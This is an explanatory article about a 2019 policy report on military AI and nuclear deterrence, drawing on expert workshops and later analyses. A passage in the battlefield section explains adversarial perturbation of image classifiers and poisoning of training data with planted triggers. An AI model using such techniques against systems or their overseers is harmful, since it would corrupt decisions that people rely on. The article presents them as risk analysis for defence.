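# "AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability", the 2019 Technology for Global Security report

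## The report, its makers and the idea of strategic stability

*AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability* is a policy paper about how military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) could affect deterrence between nuclear powers. Technology for Global Security, a Californian non-profit now called the Institute for Security and Technology, published it on 13 February 2019. Its partner was the Center for Global Security Research, a policy centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The paper grew out of workshops the two organisations held in June and September 2018. Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first or to race for a first-strike advantage.

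The abstract on the Institute for Security and Technology's page for *AI and the Military* begins with the sudden interest in AI among people who work on national security. The publisher attributes that interest to popular talk of new techniques as revolutionary, the rapid spread of machine learning through the economy, and the ambitions of America's rivals. It also reports a fear that the United States would end up "offset", because rivals might deploy AI on such a scale that American advantages no longer mattered. The Pentagon normally uses "offset" for American efforts to answer an opponent's numbers with better technology. AI was central to the most recent of these, the Third Offset Strategy of the second Obama administration, as Zachary Davis of the Livermore centre recounts in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019).

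The questions in the abstract come to this:

- Which AI technologies have military uses in the near term, and which do not?
- Which of those uses could matter for strategic stability, and by what route?
- Could AI change the basic calculation behind deterrence, in which a state weighs what an attack would gain against what retaliation would cost?
- What would AI-assisted weapons do to stability within a region, and how does regional stability bear on deterrence between the great powers?
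- How will competition in military AI affect strategic stability, and is an "AI arms race" something to worry about?
- What are the risks of unintended consequences and of strategic surprise, which Davis defines as a failure to get adequate warning of a threat large enough to shift the balance of power?

The phrase "Forever Altering" in the title is a forecast, which is much bolder than the report's stated aim of calibrating risks and rewards and identifying which issues need more research.

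In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the nation that rules in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as quoted by Davis. The same year, China issued a plan to capture the global lead in AI development by 2030 (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The White House issued an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019, two days before the date on the paper. The Defense Department released a summary of its AI strategy the same week, its first public document on the subject according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* (2019).

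### The organisations

Technology for Global Security worked on nuclear weapons before it worked on AI. In April 2016 it announced a competition to design a system by which countries could confidentially verify that their nuclear weapons and materials were secure (Technology for Global Security, 2016). It hoped to offer a million dollars in prizes, and William Perry, a former US defence secretary, was to chair the judges. In the same press release, the organisation described itself as a non-partisan network inspired by Perry and the former secretary of state George Shultz, with no government sponsor.

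Work on AI began the following year, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and International Security*. In February 2017 a law firm in Palo Alto hosted a panel on how much of the noise around AI was hyperbole. That May, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted a workshop on AI's wider effects on society. The joint work with Livermore followed in 2018. The organisers had concluded that much of the analysis available to decision-makers was "top-level, almost superficial". They compared their position to that of the RAND Corporation, which did much of the early American thinking about nuclear strategy, in the late 1940s and 1950s. By that comparison, the paper belongs to the very beginning of a field, and it makes sense to read it as an attempt to sort questions.

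Livermore set up its centre in 1996 to connect scientists and technologists with people who make security policy. The laboratory is part of the American nuclear weapons complex, while its partner, Technology for Global Security, advertised its distance from government. Livermore's role is relevant to the question of whose concerns shaped the agenda, although running a workshop together is not the same as taking sponsorship.

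In July 2020 the non-profit changed its name to the Institute for Security and Technology, as it explained in *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020). Pages it has published since then use the new name for events of 2018, which can make it look as if two different organisations were involved.

A third organisation, the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, often appears beside Technology for Global Security in this period. Nautilus is not credited on the AI paper, but the two worked together on a related subject, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry decisions and orders about nuclear weapons. On 22 and 23 January 2019, three weeks before the AI paper came out, they and Stanford University's Preventive Defense Project brought about fifty specialists to the Hoover Institution at Stanford to discuss NC3 around the world.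 *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) describes the discussion. Nautilus and Technology for Global Security published it simultaneously in May and planned to follow it with 29 specialist papers. The same three organisations had also published a report in January, *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (Nautilus Institute, 2019). The connection lasted, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK Technical and Policy Advisors* lists Peter Hayes, the director of Nautilus, as an adviser to a later project on crisis communications.

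### Authorship and the related documents

The report credits no individuals. Its cover, reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* (2024), bears the names of the two organisations and a recommended citation that lists "T4GS", the non-profit's abbreviation, as the author. The publisher's page doesn't list any individuals either.

The 2019 paper is most safely attributed to Technology for Global Security as an organisation. Philip Reiner, a former National Security Council official, was its executive director, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Philip Reiner*, and he co-wrote the NC3 synthesis report. However, his running the organisation is weak evidence that he wrote this paper. Alexa Wehsener co-wrote a different work, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, with Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Reiner, which the institute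 issued in February 2023.

The paper is one of several related documents that are easy to confuse. Two of them are dated 28 November 2018. Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018) summarises a meeting of 29 June 2018, which the organisers described as the first in a series. The organisation's *AI and Human Decision-Making* (2018) reworks much of the same text into a short position paper, adds material from small workshops with AI researchers in the Bay Area, and ends with recommendations. The recommended citations for both, and for the February paper, point to the same web page, so the organisation evidently treated the three as a set.

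In *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, written for participants in the Livermore meeting of 20 and 21 September 2018, Loss (2018) framed the issue as whether "we" would have to rethink the practice of nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade. Gasser, Loss and Reddie later summarised the proceedings in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. Its central question was, more specifically, whether the United States government should consider adjusting its approach to deterrence and strategic stability. The summary covers only the September meeting, while the February paper also drew on the June meeting.

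Davis, a senior fellow at the Livermore centre, also wrote two texts that share a main title. The centre published the first, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, in March 2019 as an "initial survey" of implications for deterrence, stability and strategic surprise. The second is the article already mentioned, which came out in October 2019 in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University. According to its introductory note, the article draws on the February paper. The note also describes that paper as a collaboration between the centre and the Livermore laboratory, which must be a slip, since the centre is part of the laboratory.

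The Davis texts closely match the published abstract and its questions, but they present Davis's own views. The article opens with almost the same sentence as the abstract, and its five guiding questions are near-copies of questions from the longer list. This overlap might suggest that Davis helped draft the February paper, though no credit says so. There are also important differences. The abstract poses the AI arms race as a question, while Davis writes that one "is under way". Davis also asks whether "we" can win a war fought with AI-guided weapons, and the abstract has no similar question.

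### What strategic stability rests on

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first or escalate during a confrontation. Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build new forces for fear of falling behind. Both depend heavily on second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate.

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a confrontation, and each believes the other could carry out a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. Each has a reason to fire early, because weapons it holds back may be destroyed. Each also knows that the other is reasoning the same way, which makes waiting seem even more dangerous. If both sides instead have submarines or mobile missiles that the other cannot find, striking first no longer prevents retaliation, so a leader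 who receives an ambiguous warning can wait for a clearer one. In calmer times, each side also has less reason to build more weapons, because extra missiles on the other side do not threaten the forces it would use to retaliate.

This is the logic of mutually assured destruction, whose central concepts, as Davis puts it, are shared vulnerability and assured retaliation. Each side holds back because the other could retaliate, so a missile defence good enough to block retaliation looks threatening to the other side, even if its owner has no wish to attack. The two parts of stability can also conflict. A state that answers a new threat to its missiles by building more of them may make the next crisis safer but worsen the arms race.

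Weapons that survive an attack are useful only if someone can order their launch, which is the purpose of NC3. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, describes its parts in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), one of the specialist papers from the Stanford workshop. Satellites and radars detect missile launches. Command systems gather the data for political leaders and commanders, and redundant, authenticated communication links carry instructions to units on land, in the air and at sea. Those units must be able to confirm that an order is genuine and report back. NC3 has to meet what specialists call the "always-never" standard, which means that the weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that authority. These requirements conflict because being ready to launch at a moment's notice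 makes a mistaken launch more likely, while adding safeguards makes it more likely that the force will be destroyed before it can respond.

According to the Hayes and colleagues report, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems steadied the superpowers during the Cold War by making retaliation credible. They also gave each side a reason to strike first, because destroying the other's command posts and links might have paralysed weapons the attacker could not reach. Both governments spent tens of billions of dollars on hardening these systems, and both still suffered false alarms that could have ended in nuclear war. NC3 has not become simpler since, and in 2017 an American general put the number of separate systems in US NC3 at 107.

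Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and analysis of information about an opponent's forces. Davis sees picking out missiles and troops in satellite and drone images as the natural starting point for military AI. Better sensors and analysis threaten mobile missiles and submarines, which survive because the other side cannot find them. Lindsay points out that the same improvements can also help a government tell a real attack from a false indication, which ought to make a mistaken launch less likely.

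People use the term "strategic stability" to mean different things. RAND analysts writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used a more demanding definition, under which stability exists when governments are not tempted to use nuclear threats or coercion against their adversaries at all. On that view a secure second strike is not enough, because allies and opponents also need reassurance. Hayes and colleagues reported from the Stanford workshop that the concept had become less meaningful than it was in the Cold War, now that states faced several adversaries at once, as well as non-state actors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and fourteen have NC3 systems, because Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have a role in delivering NATO's nuclear weapons. The February paper stayed closer to the Cold War concept. The question in its abstract is about stability "between near-peer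 powers", a phrase that fits the United States facing Russia or China much better than it fits a three-sided problem such as China, India and Pakistan.

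## What the experts at the 2018 workshops judged

The experts who met in 2018 had serious doubts about whether the AI of the day was reliable enough for the battlefield. They disagreed about how reassuring this was. Some thought an AI arms race had already begun, and others thought people were exaggerating AI's effects on security.

### The meetings as evidence

The two events in 2017 were about AI in general. The Institute for Security and Technology lists Paul Saffo, John Markoff and Randy Sabett as the speakers at the first, in Palo Alto. The second, at Andreessen Horowitz, covered international security only as part of a broader subject.

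The roundtable on 29 June 2018 focused on military uses of AI. Academics, research scientists, venture capitalists and people from industry and civil society attended. They discussed how little policymakers understood about AI, but Technology for Global Security doesn't mention any policymakers among them. Policymakers attended the workshop on 20 and 21 September, along with scholars, technical experts and company representatives. Its five panels covered strategic stability and the state of AI, the programmes of different countries, deterrence across domains such as space and cyberspace, the battlefield, and what the United States should do.

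Neither summary gives the names or number of participants. Gasser and colleagues add that the views they report from September are those of individuals, not of the organisers or the US government. When they write that "participants noted" something, they could mean one person or nearly everyone. Technology for Global Security did claim a consensus in June that the technology was not "ready for primetime". But it didn't report a vote, and when it reworked the text into a white paper, it wrote only that the technology "may not" be ready.

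Meetings like these can show which worries informed people share and where they differ, but not how likely any of the feared outcomes is, and neither summary gives a probability. Some of the September participants may also have agreed because they picked up the same view from the same article, since Loss had prepared a common reading list for them. Davis, whose March 2019 paper drew on the September workshop, claimed only to frame large questions and set an agenda.

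### The June roundtable and the white paper

The complaints in June were mostly about machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. The group thought its ability to predict events was over-hyped. One participant called it "still very reactive".

They also thought that skill at one task did not carry over to others. A system's performance could collapse if its task changed even slightly, and a war zone changes constantly. Much of the problem lay in the training data, because the systems of the time needed what Technology for Global Security called "correlated pairs", which are inputs that people have matched with the right outputs. An army can produce these for aerial photographs by having analysts mark the vehicles in each one, but it can't do so for international crises, because there have been few of them and people still argue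 about what the right decisions were. The organisers drew the general conclusion that a system cannot learn anything its designers cannot represent in numbers, and they put much of high-level military decision-making in that category. If designers have no data on the actual goal, they may train the system on a measurable stand-in, which the group thought carried a high risk of unintended consequences.

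The "black box" problem is that users cannot follow how a system reached its output. The example in June was a commander who relies on AI to locate the enemy and plan supplies. Without knowing why the system places enemy forces in a particular valley, the commander has no good basis for believing or rejecting its output. The problem also makes any later inquiry harder, because investigators have to separate the machine's contribution from the human's. Faster fighting leaves less time to check outputs, so the system needs to be more predictable. The group thought the necessary predictability was well beyond what existed, and also discussed whether fast AI would reward whoever attacked first.

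In the follow-up white paper, Technology for Global Security reduced its case to three points:

- AI worked only in narrow, well-defined domains.
- Its methods gave little insight into how it reached conclusions.
- States might deploy it before anyone had settled the ethical questions, in a race to the bottom driven by industry.

Better engineering might fix AI's narrowness and opacity, but it would probably make the race worse, because a system that works is more tempting to deploy. Technology for Global Security expected money and political power to outweigh ethical misgivings. It also blamed the profit motive for overpromising, and quoted the complaint that "we do not have the capabilities, but people think we do". It thought executives and policymakers who believed the promises were paying too little attention to opponents who might use cheap consumer AI for hostile purposes.

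Unlike the June summary, the white paper also distinguishes using AI for planning and analysis from using it to find and attack enemy forces. This distinction is useful because most of the June group's objections are much stronger against the second use.

### Whether an arms race had begun

At the first September panel, some participants said that the AI arms race was already under way and looked very different from the nuclear one. They could point to Russian and Chinese ambitions and to the spread of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Each major power worried about what the others might gain and felt compelled to compete, which made the others worry more.

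Other participants thought people had exaggerated AI's consequences for international security. They doubted that the technology would deliver what its proponents hoped for, at least in the near term, and thought it was premature to use it for lethal purposes. They cited unreliable data, the tendency of neural networks to make mistakes, and the small range of conditions in which an algorithm performed well. (A neural network is a program that passes its input through layers of calculations, which are adjusted during training.) They also said the black-box problem makes maintenance harder, because operators who can't connect a bad output to its cause don't know what to repair.

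This disagreement had already appeared in the reading list. Loss paired an article by Tom Simonite, who likened AI competition to earlier races for nuclear bombs and precision-guided weapons, with one by Elsa Kania, who argued that the analogy was too simple.

The two camps in September could both have been right, because governments that fear a rival might gain from a technology can race for it even if it later disappoints them. Gasser and colleagues expected perceptions and misperceptions in Washington, Moscow and Beijing to be central to any arms racing. If the sceptics were right, AI was less likely to give anyone a decisive advantage soon, but a frightened government was no less likely to field an unreliable system early. That is arguably the worst combination of the two views. By the end of their summary, Gasser and colleagues no longer mentioned the disagreement and wrote that an AI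 arms race "has begun", which makes the question seem more settled than it was among the panel.

### Russia, China and the $300 billion figure

The United States kept AI separate from essential security systems, particularly those that use physical force, because of the doubts about reliability. Participants worried that other countries would be less restrained. They also thought that neither Russia nor China separated commercial and government work the way the United States did.

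The second panel described a group of Russian research centres tied to the defence ministry. The most important was the Foundation for Advanced Studies, whose work included image and speech recognition, robotics and the control of autonomous weapons. Russia's priorities were uncrewed land, air and underwater vehicles, swarms, and electronic warfare. Its forces had tried some of these systems in Syria and in the Vostok 2018 exercises. Russia's weaknesses were its lack of a start-up culture and its continued dependence on Western technology.

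The panel saw China's programme as a response to the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, and called it "offsetting the offset". The programme combined AI with quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and better command and surveillance systems. The Chinese state invested in favoured companies, its "national champions", and the panel credited the 2017 AI plan with remarkably rapid innovation. China's main obstacle was a shortage of talent, which it tried to overcome through technology transfer, partnerships with multinational companies and efforts to bring home Chinese nationals who had studied abroad.

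Gasser and colleagues also wrote that China announced in 2018 that it was spending $300 billion on AI. This figure is almost certainly wrong. Beijing has never given a clear figure for its total AI investment, according to The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019).

The most careful estimate is in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Acharya and Arnold started from the Chinese finance ministry's 2018 totals for research and development. They used grant records and calls for proposals to estimate AI's share, which they put at 1 to 3 percent of basic research and 3 to 10 percent of applied research and development. That gives $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion of civilian spending. For military research, they could offer only a rough ceiling of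 about $2.7 billion. They had low to moderate confidence in the overall estimate of "a few billion dollars", but more confidence that the true figure was not tens of billions a year. The government spent $120.7 billion on all science and technology in 2018, by the same ministry's figures, so $300 billion on AI in a year would have been about two and a half times the entire budget.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2019) gave a higher estimate, though still far below $300 billion. It judged that national and local governments were spending tens of billions of dollars to carry out China's AI plans, and noted that at least two regional governments had each committed about $14.7 billion. This estimate covers more than research spending and may span several years, which could explain much of why it is higher.

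The number may have come from a different programme, Made in China 2025, which the September panel also discussed. *China's Plan to Build Its Own High-Tech Industries Worries Western Businesses* (Bradsher and Mozur, 2017) described that programme as a $300 billion plan to make China nearly self-sufficient in a range of industries, from planes to computer chips and electric cars. The total could easily have been attributed to AI alone, though this is a guess.

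### The battlefield, Project Maven and data pollution

The battlefield panel expected a lot from AI but had many caveats. Participants noted that armed forces analysed data for logistics as early as the Second World War. They thought AI was already useful for object recognition, simulation and analysis, but not ready for widespread use in lethal weapons. How much unpredictability is tolerable depends on the harm a mistake could do, which is far greater when a program picks targets than when it orders spare parts.

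The experts had little doubt that AI-guided vehicles would change warfare, because whoever processed data fastest would have the advantage. But keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve a machine's action before the machine carries it out, would use up some of the time saved. They discussed where in the sequence from detection to strike that person should sit, and with what authority, but did not settle the question.

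Its main example was Project Maven. The US Defense Department set it up in April 2017 to speed up its adoption of big data and machine learning, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Maven's software classified images in drone footage, and CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) called it the military's first operationally deployed deep-learning system (one built on many-layered neural networks). Its initial mission was to help find Islamic State fighters, according to Davis. Google was working on the project when details spread among its employees and then to the public, starting an argument about whether technology companies should build algorithms for war. On 1 June 2018, four weeks before the June roundtable, Google announced it would not renew its contract.

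The September participants warned more narrowly against removing the human from the loop for the sake of speed. Maven only picked out objects, so under the white paper's distinction it counted as analysis. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If software finds possible targets faster than analysts can check them, commanders will feel pressure to act on its unchecked output, which makes the analysis part of the attack.

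An opponent can also interfere with the data. Gasser and colleagues used "data pollution" for changes that exploit blind spots in a neural network and that neither a person nor the network would detect. For example, a simplified image classifier might compute a score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by a tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the score for the wrong label. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, that sum can be large enough to change the label even though the picture looks the same to a person.

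Attackers can also corrupt the examples a system learns from. If an opponent slips mislabelled pictures into the training data, the system may work normally for months and fail only when it encounters the pattern the opponent planted. Participants thought Russia had a comparative advantage in such attacks. The June group had already asked how anyone would detect a polluted data set. Davis points out that the black-box problem makes detection harder, because users who don't understand a system's normal reasoning can't easily tell when someone has tampered with it. Older deceptions such as decoys and camouflage also work against computer vision.

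These attacks are all forms of counter-AI, which means deceiving or corrupting an opponent's AI system. The panel mainly feared that counter-AI would lead to strikes on the wrong targets and so to escalation. For comparison, participants cited the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which did not involve AI. The bombing is good evidence that one targeting error can have lasting political effects, but we can't infer from it how often AI would cause such errors. Participants expected the danger to grow as more countries deployed AI systems, some with lower standards than the United States.

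### How the technical judgements have held up

The judgement about narrowness has proved the least accurate. In 2018 the organisers thought it would take a set of different AI systems to match the range of tasks one person can do. As of late 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and draft reports. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved a project of about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

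The change was largely in the training. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label them. This got around the shortage of "correlated pairs". It also weakened the claim about abstract ideas, because people have written a great deal about politics and strategy.

The September reading list included a more theoretical argument for narrowness, David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms perform equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems. Loss concluded that success in one domain does not necessarily carry over to others. The theorems still hold, but the average includes countless problems with no pattern to find. Real tasks share a lot of structure, which a general model can exploit.

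The low opinion of AI prediction is also out of date. Davis wrote in 2019 that machine learning could not predict elections or international conflict reliably enough for decisions about war. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the best models had probably matched elite human forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the separate spring 2026 round, whose questions resolved between January and May, but it had been 20 points in spring 2025.

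Part of Davis's objection still holds. Matching the best human forecasters does not make a system accurate enough to justify a nuclear decision, because those forecasters are often wrong too. Typical tournament questions are also about things like a carmaker's quarterly deliveries, which have plenty of past data. Nuclear crises are rare, so there is far less data to learn from and hardly any way to check a forecaster's record on them.

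The worries about reliability, opacity and manipulation have held up better, though how well depends heavily on the system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that "military AI" covers so many technologies that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. The 2018 discussions can fairly be criticised on this point, because they often used "AI" for both logistics software and autonomous weapons. The variety of technologies also limits what recent progress can prove, since a language model's success at programming is not evidence that a drone's image classifier can recognise a decoy.

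For decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend options to commanders, Wood and colleagues find that some problems have proposed solutions but many questions remain open. One is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. Another is accuracy. Clearview AI offered Ukraine its facial recognition system while the system's overall reliability was unclear. In a 2023 study of AI in nuclear command systems, the Institute for Security and Technology still listed manipulation through poisoned data among the possible causes of paralysed decisions or accidental escalation.

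The commander from the June roundtable could now ask a system to clarify its outputs. Palantir, an American software company, advertises a military data platform that takes such questions in plain English. The answers would help if they accurately described how the system reached its conclusions, but a fluent explanation can be wrong, and a commander in a hurry would have little time to check.

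## How military AI could weaken deterrence: the argument and its critics

Davis's two 2019 texts contain the fullest version of the argument that came out of the 2018 workshops. Davis argues that military AI could bring nuclear powers closer to war by making a disarming first strike look possible, speeding up fighting until diplomats have no time to act, exposing nuclear command systems to cyberattack, or giving weapons and leaders false information. Davis treats the fear of surprise attack as the most fundamental of these dangers, and it is also the most directly relevant to second-strike capability.

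### Making a first strike look possible

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), an early academic paper that cites *AI and the Military*, explains that to destroy a mobile missile or a submarine, an attacker has to find it and track it until a weapon arrives. In Davis's account, AI could make both tasks much easier. Software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors could locate the launchers, and fast, precise weapons could hit them before they moved. AI would also help missile defences track incoming warheads, and those defences could shoot down whatever the other side still managed to fire. Gasser and colleagues reported that conventional weapons alone might be enough for a technologically advanced power to carry out such an attack, or might at least appear to be enough.

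A government that fears such an attack can harden and camouflage its forces, put more of them on mobile launchers, or build more missiles. It can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before the attack lands. Gasser and colleagues wrote that adversaries would be "well-advised" to adopt this policy. The missiles would no longer have to survive an attack, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In March 2018, Vladimir Putin boasted that no missile defence could stop Russia's new weapons, which Davis interprets as an attempt to preserve assured retaliation. If that is right, one of the predicted reactions began before the workshops met.

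As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons, and its rival can locate 90 percent of them and destroy 90 percent of those it locates. The rival destroys 81, so 19 survive. If the rival's missile defences stop half of these, an average of 9.5 reach their targets. Now suppose AI improves all three rates.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons the attacker locates | 90% | 98% |
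| Share of located weapons it destroys | 90% | 95% |
| Weapons that survive, out of 100 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Share of survivors that defences stop | 50% | 70% |
| Weapons that arrive, on average | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Chance that none arrives | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 8 |

Even with the better technology, the attacker still faces about an 88 percent chance that at least one nuclear weapon gets through, and probably more than one would. Davis also argues, without giving numbers, that slightly better odds of destroying nearly all of an opponent's weapons would still leave an attacker with catastrophic risks and uncertainty about what would happen after the attack.

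The defender, however, has lost nearly four-fifths of its expected retaliation and has good reason to react. It could get back to 9.5 arriving weapons by expanding its arsenal to about 460, or by hiding its weapons well enough to reduce the share the attacker can locate from 98 percent to about 72 percent. Launch on warning would be quicker and cheaper than either. If the defender fired all 100 weapons before the attack landed, about 30 would get through, but this may also be the most dangerous option for everybody.

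The chances in the last row hold only if failures are independent, meaning that missing one launcher makes the attacker no more likely to miss the next. This is unrealistic, because a trick that hides one launcher from software will probably hide others. Suppose instead that the improved system finds every weapon 98 times out of 100 and finds nothing the other two times. The average number of arriving weapons is still 2.1, but the chance that none arrives rises to about one in five, and there is a one-in-fifty chance that around 30 arrive. An attacker could not easily tell which kind of system it had without launching the attack.

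### Whether AI could find the weapons

Participants in the September workshop thought it was premature to say that a disarming strike was actually possible. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains why it might remain infeasible. A launcher can move while the attacker passes on its location and the weapon flies to it, so the attacker would have to keep track of every launcher across a large country at once, while the defender was trying to hide them.

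Submarines are even harder to track. Some, including British and Chinese ones, have to pass through known chokepoints, where an attacker could place sensors in advance. But Horowitz thinks monitoring them would take a very large number of sensors, along with advances in batteries and miniature electronics. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, and they would struggle to report what they found because communicating under water is difficult. AI does not directly solve most of these problems.

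AI might also help the side that is hiding. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could become a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective. In the example above, better decoys could lower the share of weapons the attacker locates and so cancel its gains.

The best reply to these objections is that AI could also speed up the research on which the other technologies depend. *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. That would bring a century's worth of advances by 2040, while navies plan submarines to serve for decades. The United States intends to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before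 the last of them first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired. One possible route is superconductors, which can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes but normally need extreme cooling. AI might help find materials that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

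Pruet and colleagues assumed the tenfold speed-up rather than forecasting it. They also considered it an open question whether AI could make the most disruptive discoveries, although they thought the case that it would substantially advance science was getting stronger. Even if it does, someone still has to manufacture a network of undersea sensors, install it and test it against real submarines, and AI will probably speed up those steps less than the theory and design. Horowitz's objections are therefore convincing for the near term, but much less so for a submarine that has to stay hidden into the second half of the century.

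These objections also concern what an attacker can actually do, whereas Davis and Gasser and colleagues thought that the mere perception of a first-strike capability could be destabilising. A defender knows more than its opponent about how well it hides its own forces, which should reassure it somewhat. But it doesn't know what the opponent's sensors can detect, and the opponent has good reason to keep that secret.

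### Which governments would take the risk

Faster and more automated launch procedures reduce a government's control over its own weapons. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government's willingness to give up some control depends on how secure it feels. A state confident that it could retaliate after an attack gains little from automation and has no reason to accept the added risk of accidents, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour may accept that risk.

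Their main historical case is Perimeter, a semi-automated system that the Soviet Union reportedly built to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ, but in most, officers would switch it on during a crisis, and sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, seismic shocks and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If the system detected an explosion and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass authority to launch to people lower in the chain of command. Perimeter shows that at least one nuclear power took the idea seriously long before modern machine learning.

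In a 2026 article, Horowitz applies the same reasoning to the present and suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Autocratic governments may also want fewer soldiers involved in a launch because they worry about disloyalty. But armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to stay in control, which are both reasons to avoid automation. The September participants thought it highly unlikely that any leader would knowingly hand launch authority to a machine. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the dispute.

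Confidence in a deterrent also depends on more than the size and quality of the arsenal. In a 2019 proposal quoted in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated strategic response system based on AI to maintain its deterrent. If strategists in a country with such large and varied nuclear forces can reach this conclusion, those in weaker states surely could too. The theory also implies that one country's better sensors may lead another to take new risks. Better American ISR could lead Russia, China or North Korea to adopt hastier launch procedures, which would expose the United States to their false alarms.

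### Less time for diplomacy

On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except "direct military action right now". Within ten days, the American and Soviet governments had settled the crisis through diplomacy. Davis uses the episode to argue that speed, which helps to win battles, can be a serious disadvantage in a nuclear crisis. AI-driven surveillance and autonomous weapons could leave diplomats less time. The battlefield systems under discussion in 2019 also did not take negotiations into account, and an analysis of the military situation alone might have supported LeMay's advice.

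The example shows that waiting can help, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because LeMay reached his view without a computer and Kennedy was free to reject it. A faster recommendation does not by itself force a faster decision. A leader loses the freedom to wait when the opponent could do irreversible damage in the meantime.

Horowitz describes the fear that AI-enabled forces could win a conventional war so quickly that the losing side would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Its leaders might prepare by adopting launch on warning or by giving commanders launch authority in advance. Gasser and colleagues add that a surprise attack that fails to win immediately is likely to provoke an escalated response, parts of which might be automatic. Horowitz counters that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war has gone badly and that time is short.

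AI can also give leaders more time. Suppose missiles take 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to confirm the warning, which leaves a leader 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the warning in two minutes would give the leader eight more. Whether the leader gains time overall depends on how much time the opponent's faster weapons take away and on whether the leader trusts the software enough to skip a second check.

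Lonergan argues that speed can also undermine the reassurance that deterrence requires. A threat to retaliate very quickly may be more credible because it is harder to block, but the opponent also has to believe that it will avoid punishment if it holds back. That is harder to believe if machines can start retaliation faster than anyone can stop it. Delegating decisions to AI agents creates the same problem, even if the opponent is only unsure whether a person could call them off.

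### Attacks on command systems

As in the Cold War, cutting the links that carry launch orders could prevent retaliation. Davis adds that AI could help an attacker map computer networks, find their weaknesses and identify the parts most worth disrupting. A government under such an attack might face a "use it or lose it" choice and order a nuclear launch while it still could.

Davis doesn't explain how this would happen, but the danger depends on whether and when a government discovers the intrusion. It feels no pressure from an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and if it finds one in peacetime, it can repair the damage. The danger is greatest when it finds one during a crisis and can't tell how far the intruder has got. The intruder might only have been spying, or might have meant to disrupt conventional forces that share communication links with nuclear ones. Horowitz warns that this kind of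 overlap could put nuclear systems at risk even in a conventional war.

Defenders can also use AI to watch for intruders and find malicious software. Davis expected AI to help attackers and defenders equally. If defenders find most intrusions early, the effect should be stabilising, although a better detector could also reveal a long-standing intrusion at a dangerous moment.

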